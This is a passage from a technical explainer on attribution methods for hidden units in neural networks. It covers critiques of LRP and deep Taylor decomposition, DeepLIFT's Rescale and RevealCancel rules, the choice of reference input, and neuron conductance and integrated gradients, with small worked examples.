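Montavon and colleagues chose a rule mainly by the values that a layer's inputs can take. They recommended the $z^+$-rule for inputs that are never negative, such as ReLU activations, and the $w^2$-rule for inputs of either sign. Sixt and Landgraf object that choosing a rule this way doesn't single out a root point. The example supports their objection, because the root point $\left(1-\tfrac r3,\;1+\tfrac{1-r}{2}\right)$ produces the scores $r$ and $1-r$ for any number $r$. Requiring root points to be values that a ReLU can output rules out only $r$ above 3, so scores of −5 and 6 would be acceptable,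 with a root point at (8/3, 4).

Their proofs extend the objection to whole networks. If the root points stay constant when the activations change slightly, the deep Taylor scores of a ReLU network take the form of the gradient times the input's difference from the root point. If the root points move with the activations, the derivative in the next expansion has an extra term for that movement. The theory does not constrain this term, so a suitable choice of moving root points can justify any scores. They contrast this with Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players in game theory and are uniquely determined by four axioms.

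Sixt and Landgraf also show that a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the actual activations, where the network's gradient is constant. The propagation rules don't ensure this. In a small random network with three layers, root points under the γ-rule with γ = 1 had the same gradient as the input in only 38.7% of cases. In about 14%, the network's output at the root point was identical to the original output, so the difference between the two points couldn't explain the output. These figures come from an untrained network and may not be typical, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't follow from the theory.

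This removes a reason for trusting the rules in advance, but doesn't prove that they give bad scores. A researcher who ranks hidden units with LRP therefore has to state the rule and test the ranking in some other way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise lists modified propagation rules among the hidden choices that can lead to failed sanity checks.

### Scores that ignore the output

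Gu, Yang and Tresp reported in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) that LRP's heatmaps often failed to distinguish classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), attributed the problem to rules that pass on only positive shares.

With the $z^+$-rule and no biases, every share is zero or positive and the shares of each unit sum to 1. Passing scores down through many layers therefore amounts to repeated averaging. Suppose every layer has two units. The left one passes 70% of its score to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, while the right unit passes on 40% and 60%. Start once with the whole score on the left unit and once with it on the right:

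| Layers passed | Starting on the left | Starting on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the scores hardly depend on where they started. In matrix form, each layer multiplies the scores by a non-negative matrix $Z_l^+$, and Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1:

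$$Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_k^+\;\approx\;c\,d^{\top}.$$

Multiplying the matrix $c\,d^{\top}$ by any starting scores $s$ gives $c\,(d^{\top}s)$, so the choice of output can change the overall size of the result but not the proportions between units. Fully connected layers meet the conditions of the proof. In convolutional layers, mixing across image positions is slower because each filter covers only a small patch.

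To measure the effect, the researchers ran the backward pass twice, each time replacing the scores at the top of the network with different random numbers, and compared the results at each layer. They tested a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (a deeper image classifier) on 200 images each. In the convolutional layers they compared the channel scores at each position separately, so the measurement applies directly to hidden units. Most methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. The exceptions were the 0-rule and DeepLIFT. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, even though it passes on negative shares and the proof doesn't cover it. Raising them to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence in VGG-16 but made the heatmaps rather noisy.

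A hidden layer just below the output is much less affected than one twenty layers down, because its scores have passed through few matrices. Mixing rules only partly helps. When Sixt and colleagues used the 0-rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in its convolutional layers, the heatmaps did respond to changes in the top layers, but those layers mostly made whole regions brighter or darker and couldn't bring out different details within a region. The mixture didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. The same convergence should also make CRP's second pass less informative if it uses the $z^+$-rule, because different channels at the same position would produce increasingly similar heatmaps.

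A heatmap can look right despite this. Arras and colleagues reported that the $z^+$-rule highlighted the correct objects when a network answered questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed the highlighted object, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question left the heatmap visually unchanged. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the heatmap could reflect the question without depending on the answer. A simple check for hidden units is to score the same layer for two competing outputs and see whether the ranking changes.

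### What randomization can test

Much of the earlier evidence against these methods came from randomization tests. In these tests, a researcher replaces the weights of the top layers with random numbers, which destroys what those layers learned, and checks whether the heatmap changes. Methods whose heatmaps stay similar score poorly. Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, argue that this is a poor way to rank methods.

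Part of their argument is that the structural similarity index, the usual measure of how much two heatmaps resemble each other, favours gradient-based methods. The index contains the covariance between the maps, which is close to 0 for unrelated noise, so a method that produced random heatmaps would get an excellent result. Gradient-based heatmaps are often noisy in deep networks.

Binder and colleagues also argue that accurate scores shouldn't change completely when a network's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, no set of weights above them can make that part affect the output. In networks with skip connections, some activations also pass a randomized layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the outputs still correlated with the original ones, and the part of the LRP heatmap that came through the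 skip connection stayed almost the same.

Large activations have a similar effect, and this matters most for hidden units. Suppose two groups of equal size feed a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the smaller activations match or exceed a positive contribution from the larger ones is about 3%. So a large score will often be correct for a unit with a large activation even when the layers above it have random weights, especially if the test ignores the sign of the scores.

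Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization should serve only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the scores at all. That is a fair objection to ranking methods by similarity, but it doesn't answer the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. Their proof doesn't involve randomized weights, and their comparison of random starting scores leaves the network intact. The $z^+$-rule's scores converge because of the rule itself. (*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reinterprets such heatmaps as showing the input information that a network used, rather than a score for each input. That may rescue the heatmaps, but it's no help to someone who wants to rank units.)

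Binder and colleagues found evidence for some LRP variants. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how quickly the network's prediction fell. Several LRP variants identified influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. However, the test altered only the images and did not directly change any hidden units.

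## DeepLIFT and scores relative to a reference input

LRP divides up the output value, and at $x=2$ in the small network the output bias receives all of it. DeepLIFT divides up the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, called the reference input in DeepLIFT. A bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels and gets no share.

### Multipliers and their chain rule

Like attribution patching, DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes run on the reference input and the actual input. For each unit, they give a reference activation $a_i^0$ and a difference from reference $\Delta a_i=a_i-a_i^0$, where $a_i$ is the activation on the actual input. The output's difference from reference is $\Delta F$.

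Let $C_{i\to t}$ be the part of a later unit's difference $\Delta a_t$ that the method assigns to unit $i$. Shrikumar and colleagues require these contributions to add up to $\Delta a_t$, and define the multiplier as the contribution per unit of change:

$$m_{i\to t}=\frac{C_{i\to t}}{\Delta a_i}.$$

A multiplier resembles a derivative, but covers the whole change from the reference instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If unit $i$ affects the output through the units $j$ of the next layer, then

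$$m_{i\to F}=\sum_j m_{i\to j}\,m_{j\to F}.$$

This chain rule keeps the scores complete from one layer to the next:

$$\sum_i m_{i\to F}\,\Delta a_i=\sum_j m_{j\to F}\sum_i m_{i\to j}\,\Delta a_i=\sum_j m_{j\to F}\,\Delta a_j=\Delta F.$$

The backward pass can therefore stop at any hidden layer that suffices to compute the output. The score of a hidden unit there is its multiplier times its difference from reference:

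$$s_i=m_{i\to F}\,\Delta a_i.$$

We still have to choose the multiplier for each single step. For a weighted sum, $\Delta z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,\Delta a_i$, so the multiplier is the weight $w_{ji}$.

### The Rescale rule

A nonlinearity such as a ReLU has only one input, its pre-activation $z$, so the whole change in its output must belong to the change in $z$. The multiplier is then

$$m=\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}=\frac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}.$$

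Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier is the average slope of $f$ between the reference and actual pre-activations, $(f(z) - f(z^0))/(z - z^0)$. The backward pass is therefore ordinary backpropagation with this slope in place of the derivative of $f$. If $z$ is very close to $z^0$, the division becomes unstable, so the rule uses the derivative instead.

Here is the small network at $x=2$ with the reference $x=0$, where $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$ and $F=1-u$:

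| | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-activation of $u$ | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| $u$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $F$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier at the inner ReLU, $u$, is $(-1)/(-3)=\tfrac13$. On the way from either hidden unit to the output there are also two weights of −1, so both units have the multiplier $(-1)\times\tfrac13\times(-1)=\tfrac13$. Their scores are

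$$s_1=\tfrac13\times 2=\tfrac23,\qquad s_2=\tfrac13\times 1=\tfrac13,$$

and these add up to 1, as completeness requires.

Gradient times activation gave both units 0 because the slope of $u$ at −2 is 0. Between the reference and −2, however, the slope is 1 for the first third of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average slope of ⅓ includes the part where the units still affected the output. At $x=1.25$, the multiplier is ⅔ and the scores are 0.83 and 0.17. Ablating $h_1$ there lowers the output by 0.75, so 0.83 is much closer than the gradient score of 0. Overshoot disappears too. In the earlier example where the output is $\max(y-1,0)$ and $y=1.01$, the unit now scores 0.01, which is its true effect.

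A ReLU that is off can also receive a score if it was on for the reference. In the earlier case where such a unit fell from 2 to 0 and the output fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the unit scores −0.4. The Rescale rule then divides this score between the unit's two inputs in the ratio 1 to 2.

Still, the scores for the small network at $x=2$ divide a joint effect in proportion to how far each unit moved from its reference value. They do not predict the effect of ablating one unit alone, which is zero there. LRP gave the same scores, ⅔ and ⅓, when it redistributed the bias's share in proportion to the contributions.

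Saturation can still distort comparisons between inputs, because the scores can't add up to more than the change in the output. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1+x_2$ with a reference of 0 for both. If $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0$, the output rises from 0.5 to 1 and $x_1$ scores 0.5. If both are 100, each scores only 0.25, although the value of $x_1$ is the same. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore score contributions to the logit, where $x_1$ gets 100 in both cases. With several classes, they also subtract each unit's mean contribution over all the logits, since a unit that raises every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities.

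### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can miss units that cancel each other. Consider two hidden units with activations $a=3$ and $b=1$, both 0 for the reference, and a network that computes the smaller of the two:

$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

The ReLU's pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Unit $a$ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Unit $b$ contributes −1 to the ReLU, which becomes 1 because the ReLU's output is subtracted. The scores are (0, 1), even though setting either unit to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Unit $b$ can lower the ReLU's output only because $a$ makes the pre-activation positive, and a single multiplier for both units ignores this dependence. Gradient times activation gives the same scores.

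The RevealCancel rule splits the change in pre-activation into $\Delta z^+$, the sum of the positive contributions, and $\Delta z^-$, the sum of the negative ones. It measures the effect of each part twice, once when it comes first and once when the other part is already there, and takes the average:

$$\Delta a^+=\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^-+\Delta z^+)-f(z^0+\Delta z^-)\big],$$

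$$\Delta a^-=\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^-)-f(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-f(z^0+\Delta z^+)\big].$$

The two lines add up to $f(z^0+\Delta z^++\Delta z^-)-f(z^0)$, the full change in activation. The rule uses separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts, $\Delta a^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta a^-/\Delta z^-$.

In the example, $\Delta z^+=3$ comes from $a$ and $\Delta z^-=-1$ comes from $b$:

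| Order | Effect of $a$ on the ReLU | Effect of $b$ on the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ first | 0 → 3, so +3 | 3 → 2, so −1 |
| $b$ first | 0 → 2, so +2 | 0 → 0, so 0 |
| Average | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Unit $a$ now scores $3-2.5=0.5$ and unit $b$ scores $0-(-0.5)=0.5$. The rule recognizes that the output needs both.

Considering the positive and negative contributions separately can also be a drawback. Take a unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$ whose inputs contribute +3 and −2 to $z$, with $z=0$ for the reference. The actual input gives $z=1$, so the unit is off for both the actual input and the reference, and the Rescale rule gives both contributions a score of zero. RevealCancel assigns +½ to the positive input and −½ to the negative one, because +3 alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule's zeros if activity below the threshold is just noise.

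They found both problems in a network trained on simulated DNA. One of its tasks was to recognize sequences containing two motifs, the short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. The Rescale rule sometimes gave strong TAL1 motifs a score of 0 or less even when both motifs were present. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but also using it in the convolutional layers added noise. They suspect that inactive convolutional filters have often received only noise. Shrikumar and colleagues reported in 2018 that version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software therefore uses Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in fully connected ones by default.

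### How close the rules come to Shapley values

RevealCancel's average over two orders is a small Shapley calculation. A unit's Shapley value is the change in output when that unit switches from its reference activation to its actual one, averaged over all orders in which the units can switch one at a time. For $\min(3,1)$, whichever unit switches second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

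In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) describe DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules as approximations of Shapley values. Each rule sorts a unit's inputs into groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group, and divides that value among the group's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Rescale uses one group, while RevealCancel uses two, one for positive contributions and one for negative. More groups would give a finer approximation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

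In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lower the pre-activation of $u$, so RevealCancel puts them in the same group and returns ⅔ and ⅓, just like Rescale. But their Shapley values are ½ and ½, because whichever unit comes first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Even with exact Shapley values at every step, chaining the steps through a deep network doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network.

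The approximation also depends on how the network arranges its computation. For activations that are never negative, the small network's output can also be written as

$$F=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1)-h_2\big).$$

At $h_1=2$ and $h_2=1$, the inner ReLU falls from 1 to 0 while its pre-activation falls from 1 to −1, so its multiplier is ½. The outer ReLU has the same values, so its multiplier is also ½. The multiplier of $h_1$ is therefore ¼ and that of $h_2$ is ½, and both units score ½. In the earlier version of the same function, $h_1$ scored twice as much as $h_2$. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on implementation as a reason one might not always prefer DeepLIFT. Shapley values depend only on the function and the reference, so both units score ½ in both versions.

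### What the reference leaves out

Every score contains the factor $\Delta a_i$, so a unit with the same activation on both inputs scores 0 whatever it does downstream. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Both units are 1 for the actual input, and for the reference $a$ is 0 but $b$ is still 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ gets all the credit. Setting $b$ to zero would remove the whole output, but setting it to its reference activation would change nothing. Its score of 0 is correct for a question about what distinguishes the two inputs, and quite misleading for someone who wants to know which units the computation needs. (The units that feed $b$ can still have nonzero scores, but those that pass through $b$ cancel.)

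Changing the reference changes the scores of the other units too. Here is the small network at $x=2$ again, under the Rescale rule:

| Reference input | Reference output | Score of $h_1$ | Score of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $x=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When there are several plausible references, one can average either the references or the scores. The two methods agree for linear models but can differ otherwise. For example, averaging the references 0 and 1 gives a reference of 0.5 and scores of 0.30 and 0.20, while averaging the scores for 0 and 1 gives 0.33 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues show that averaging the scores is the right choice if the aim is a Shapley value for a whole set of references.

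The same paper has a good example of how explanations of one prediction can answer different questions depending on the reference, though it concerns inputs and not hidden units. A network predicted a 74-year-old man's risk of death within fifteen years. With the general population as the reference, his age and sex were the main factors. With other older men as the reference, sex had no influence, age had less, and physical activity had much more.

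### References for images, DNA and text

For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a reference input of all zeros because zero was the background colour. What zero represents depends on how the pixels are scaled. Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels of the same dataset from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so an input of all zeros is a uniform grey.

Photographs have no natural background to use as a reference. A black reference gives black pixels a difference of 0 and therefore no credit, even when they form the object. Chen and colleagues showed this with dark photographs of a plane, a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels received far more of the score when the researchers averaged over 1,000 random training images instead. Ancona and colleagues say the problem is that a reference has to be a possible input, so a value that stands for "missing" also stands for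 "black". According to *GANMEX* (2020), a blurred copy of the image used as a reference biases the scores towards fine detail, and the nearest training image of another class, another choice of reference, is often not very near.

Networks that read DNA usually represent each letter by four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0, so four zeros match no letter. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* uses four zeros as a reference to stand for an unknown letter, but the network's response to them can be arbitrary. For example, a filter with weights of 5, 4, 4 and 3 for A, C, G and T and no bias gives the same response to every real letter as a filter with weights of 1, 0, 0 and −1 and a bias of 4. But the difference between the responses to A and the reference is 5 for the first filter and 1 for the second. In 2016, Shrikumar and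 colleagues recommended the second form, in which the weights average 0 and four zeros produce the average response to the four letters.

Most recent genomics work with DeepLIFT uses shuffled copies of the sequence as references. *ChromBPNet*, which models how accessible DNA is to proteins, averages DeepLIFT scores over 20 copies, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100. The shuffling preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up the motifs. Averaging over several copies helps because a shuffled letter will sometimes match the original by chance, and that position then scores 0.

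Shuffling also determines which hidden units can get a nonzero score. A unit that detects a motif usually has a lower activation on the shuffled copies, so it can get a large score. A unit that measures only the proportion of G and C in the whole sequence has the same activation on every copy and scores 0, even if the prediction relies on it. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses this effect deliberately, with a related method, by keeping masked stretches of DNA identical in all the references so that they receive no score.

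For text, a reference of zeros again does not correspond to any word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions a paraphrase as an alternative. A second prompt can also serve as the reference, as in attribution patching.

There is no general recipe for choosing a reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to compute a good one from data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found that the choice also matters for tabular data, where it can significantly change how well the scores identify informative features.

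### Products and maxima

The rules so far cover weighted sums and nonlinearities with one input. Ancona and colleagues show that they lose completeness when a network multiplies activations. Their example is

$$h(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Let the reference be (0, 0) and the input (3, 5). The two ReLUs rise from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 5, and the output, their product, rises from 0 to 10. The product has no rule of its own, so its ordinary gradient applies, which is 5 for the first ReLU and 2 for the second. The scores are $5\times2=10$ and $2\times5=10$. They add up to 20, but they should add up to 10, the change in the output.

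For a general product $pq$, the change from the reference has three terms:

$$\Delta(pq)=q^0\,\Delta p+p^0\,\Delta q+\Delta p\,\Delta q.$$

The gradient counts the last term, the joint effect, once for each factor. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had already included a rule that avoids this by giving half of the joint effect to each:

$$m_p=q^0+\tfrac12\Delta q,\qquad m_q=p^0+\tfrac12\Delta p.$$

The multipliers in the example become 2.5 and 1, and both ReLUs score 5, which is also the Shapley value of each. The 2017 paper dropped this rule and listed recurrent networks, many of which multiply activations by gates, as an open problem. Ancona and colleagues used the 2017 rules on such a network, an LSTM that classified film reviews, and advised against this use because the scores were not meaningful.

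Max-pooling causes a similar failure. Suppose two units have reference activations of 4 and 3 and actual activations of 1 and 3, so their maximum falls from 4 to 3. The gradient of the maximum is 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second, but the second unit's activation hasn't changed, so both units score 0 and the drop of 1 is unexplained. The 2016 rule for maxima would assign the whole drop to the second unit, but no finite multiplier can turn that unit's difference of 0 into −1.

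## Neuron conductance and integrated gradients on a hidden layer

DeepLIFT needs a separate rule for every kind of operation, and its 2017 version has none for products. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients the same year. Their method uses only ordinary derivatives, but computes them at many points between the baseline input and the actual one. Neuron conductance applies this method to hidden units.

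### Integrated gradients

The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the input is $x(t)=x'+t(x-x')$. With a photograph and a black baseline, this looks like the same photograph slowly getting brighter. The score of input $i$ is its total change times the average gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x(t)}dt.$$

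The scores are complete because of the chain rule. Each input changes at the constant rate $x_i-x_i'$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(x(t))=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x(t)}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $F(x)-F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. This also holds for a ReLU network, as long as the line crosses the network's kinks only at isolated points.

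The small network's single input $x$ moves from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until $x$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so its average is ½ and the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The score equals the full change in the output, even though the gradient at $x=2$ is 0.

### Splitting the gradient at a hidden layer

Take a hidden layer with units $h_1,\dots,h_m$ that suffice to compute the output. The chain rule splits the gradient for input $i$ into one term per hidden unit:

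$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep only the term for one unit and put it back into the integral. This gives the part of input $i$'s score that flows through unit $j$:

$$C_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The total conductance of the unit is the sum over all inputs, $C_j=\sum_i C_{ij}$. One can picture the numbers $C_{ij}$ as a table with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. By the chain rule, every row adds up to that input's integrated gradient. Every column adds up to that unit's conductance. Adding up the whole table in either order gives the same total, so

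$$\sum_j C_j=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i=F(x)-F(x').$$

This proves completeness for any single layer that every path from input to output passes through. If a skip connection bypassed the layer, the chain rule would have another term, and the units' scores would sum to the change in output minus the skip connection's contribution.

In the small network, $h_1$ rises with $x$ along the whole line, but the output responds only until $x=1$, so the conductance of $h_1$ is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The other unit, $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, has conductance 0 because $\partial h_2/\partial x$ is 0 until $x=1$ and $\partial F/\partial h_2$ is 0 after that.

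Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that conductance is 0 for a unit that never affects the output and for a unit that never responds to the input. The unit $h_2$ responds to the input and can affect the output, but its conductance is still 0 because, along the path from the baseline to the input, it starts to change only after the output has stopped depending on it.

Conductance needs no special rule for products. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where DeepLIFT's scores summed to 20, the two ReLUs have conductances of 6⅔ and 3⅓, which correctly sum to 10. The first ReLU gets more because it starts rising only when the other factor is already fairly large.

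### The same score as a path integral

The formula for $C_j$ contains $\partial h_j/\partial x_i$, the derivative of a hidden unit with respect to an input. Evaluating it for every pair of hidden unit and input takes a lot of computation. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2018 that the total can be computed without these derivatives.

Their proof has three steps. First, move the sum over inputs inside the integral. Second, take $\partial F/\partial h_j$ out of the sum, since it is the same for every input:

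$$C_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i-x_i')\right)dt.$$

Third, notice that $x_i-x_i'$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes. By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is then the rate at which the hidden unit itself changes:

$$C_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{dt}\,dt.$$

This is the formula for path integrated gradients, a version of integrated gradients that allows curved paths. Here the variables are the hidden units, and their activations trace the path as the input moves in a straight line. This path usually bends. In the small network, $(h_1,h_2)$ goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then turns and goes to (2, 1).

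The formula depends on what the later layers compute but not on how they are written. Rewriting the small network with nested ReLUs changed its DeepLIFT scores, but the conductances are 1 and 0 for both versions.

To compute the integral, Shrikumar and colleagues divide the line into $n$ equal steps, with $x^{(k)}=x'+\tfrac kn(x-x')$, and replace the integral with a Riemann sum:

$$C_j\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}\Big(h_j(x^{(k)})-h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

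With five steps in the small network, $x$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient for $h_1$ is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the others, so $h_1$ scores $0.4+0.4=0.8$. With 25 steps it scores 0.96. The exact scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, so a researcher can compare the sum of the approximate scores with this difference and add steps until the two are close. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for ordinary integrated gradients.

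Each step of the Riemann sum requires the change in each hidden unit and the gradient $\partial F/\partial h_j$. The changes come from subtracting activations that two forward passes have already computed. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units in the layer, because standard software is good at finding the derivatives of one output with respect to many variables. The original formula requires the derivatives of many hidden units with respect to many inputs, which would take a backward pass for every hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues had added several gradient operators to TensorFlow to get these derivatives, but this scaled so badly that they limited one of their analyses to 100 images.

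The shortcut gives only the total, so a researcher who wants to know which pixels act through a unit still needs the separate $C_{ij}$. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a similar shortcut for a region of the image. At each step, they move only the pixels in that region a little further along the line, record how much each hidden unit changes, and multiply this change by the unit's gradient as before.

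In a photograph of two traffic lights, most of the integrated gradients fell on the right-hand light. Removing the 1% of neurons in one layer with the highest scores for that region moved the integrated gradients to the left-hand light and raised the classifier's confidence slightly, from 0.98 to nearly 1. Removing the top 1% by total conductance scattered the integrated gradients over the image and lowered the confidence to 0.94. This is a single photograph, but it shows that the two rankings can pick out different neurons.

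### Internal influence

A few months before conductance, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler score, internal influence, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. It is the average of $\partial F/\partial h_j$ over a set of inputs that the researcher chooses. If the set is a single input, the score is the gradient, and if it is all the images of one class, the score measures how much unit $j$ matters for that class in general. The output $F$ can also be the difference between two classes. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential filter in one layer of VGG-16 mostly highlighted the top of the car.

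To compare it with conductance, Dhamdhere and colleagues average over the points on the line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,dt.$$

This is the conductance formula without the factor $dh_j/dt$, so the score depends on the scale of the unit, as the raw gradient does. In the small network, both hidden units get ½, because the output responds to both for the first half of the line. These scores add up to 1 only by coincidence, since at $x=4$ the output is still 1 but each unit gets ¼.

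Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the only hidden unit is $h=-x$ and the output is $F=h$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the unit and the output both fall from 0 to −1. The unit's conductance is −1, which equals the change in the output, but its internal influence is +1.

A ReLU can't go below 0, but the same sign error occurs when a ReLU is less active than it was on the baseline. In the small network, $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)$ falls from 1 to 0, which raises the output $F=1-u$ from 0 to 1. The conductance of $u$ is 1, but its internal influence is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues also found wrong signs in a real network that classified reviews as positive or negative.

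Leino and colleagues dispute that these signs are wrong. They distinguish attribution, which is how much of the output is due to a unit, from influence, which is how sensitive the output is to it. As a measure of influence, +1 is correct for $h$, since raising $h$ would raise the output. They also see no reason why a measure of influence should be complete, and point out that game theory has two well-known indices of voting power, only one of which is complete. Which index is appropriate depends on how independent the voters are.

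I think this defence works for the question they ask. But it doesn't help someone predict what will happen if a unit returns to its baseline activation. That depends on how far, and in which direction, the unit's activation has moved from that baseline, and internal influence measures neither.

Leino and colleagues also object that inputs partway along the line may look nothing like real data, and that a network behaves unpredictably on such inputs. They therefore prefer to average over real images. This objection applies to conductance as well.

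### Three paths through the small network

The path integral works for any curve that leads from a layer's baseline activations to its actual ones. If all the units move together along the curve, the scores are complete, by the same argument as for the input. The individual scores can still depend on the curve. Here are three ways to move $h_1$ from 0 to 2 and $h_2$ from 0 to 1:

| Path | $h_1$ and $h_2$ at time $t$ | Scores | Sum |
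|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in input space | $2t$ and $\max(0,\,2t-1)$ | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Straight line in activation space | $2t$ and $t$ | ⅔, ⅓ | 1 |
| One unit moves, the other stays at its actual value | $2t$ and 1 for $h_1$; 2 and $t$ for $h_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 |

The output is $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$, so if both activations only increase, each unit's score equals its activation when $h_1+h_2$ reaches 1.

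On the straight path in input space, the sum of the activations reaches 1 at $x=1$, where they are 1 and 0. On the straight path in activation space, it reaches 1 at $t=\tfrac13$, where they are ⅔ and ⅓. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives scores of ⅔ and ⅓. A path that raised $h_2$ first would reach a sum of 1 at (0, 1) and give all the credit to $h_2$. Any division of the 1 between the two units results from some such path.

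One argument for the path in input space is that it only passes through activations that the network can produce. The straight path in activation space passes through $h_1=1$ and $h_2=\tfrac12$, but $h_1$ is 1 only when $x=1$, and then $h_2$ is 0, so the later layers have never received this combination. However, the path in input space may pass through inputs that the network has never received, such as a point halfway between the codes of two words.

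Arora and colleagues describe a hybrid called IG-inputs, which moves the input in a straight line but multiplies each unit's average gradient by its total change instead of adding up the products step by step. They consider this a reasonable approximation of conductance if the unit changes at a fairly constant rate. It is a poor approximation for $h_2$, which changes only in the second half of the line but has a nonzero gradient only in the first half. The hybrid still multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of ½. The two units' scores are 1 and ½, which sum to 1.5.

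The paths give the same scores when the units don't interact. Suppose the output is a sum $\sum_j f_j(h_j)$, in which each term depends on one unit. The gradient for a unit then depends only on that unit's own activation, so its score is the change in $f_j$ between the start and end of the path. The choice of path therefore matters only for the part of the output that depends jointly on several units, as it does on $h_1$ and $h_2$ here.

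### Moving one unit at a time

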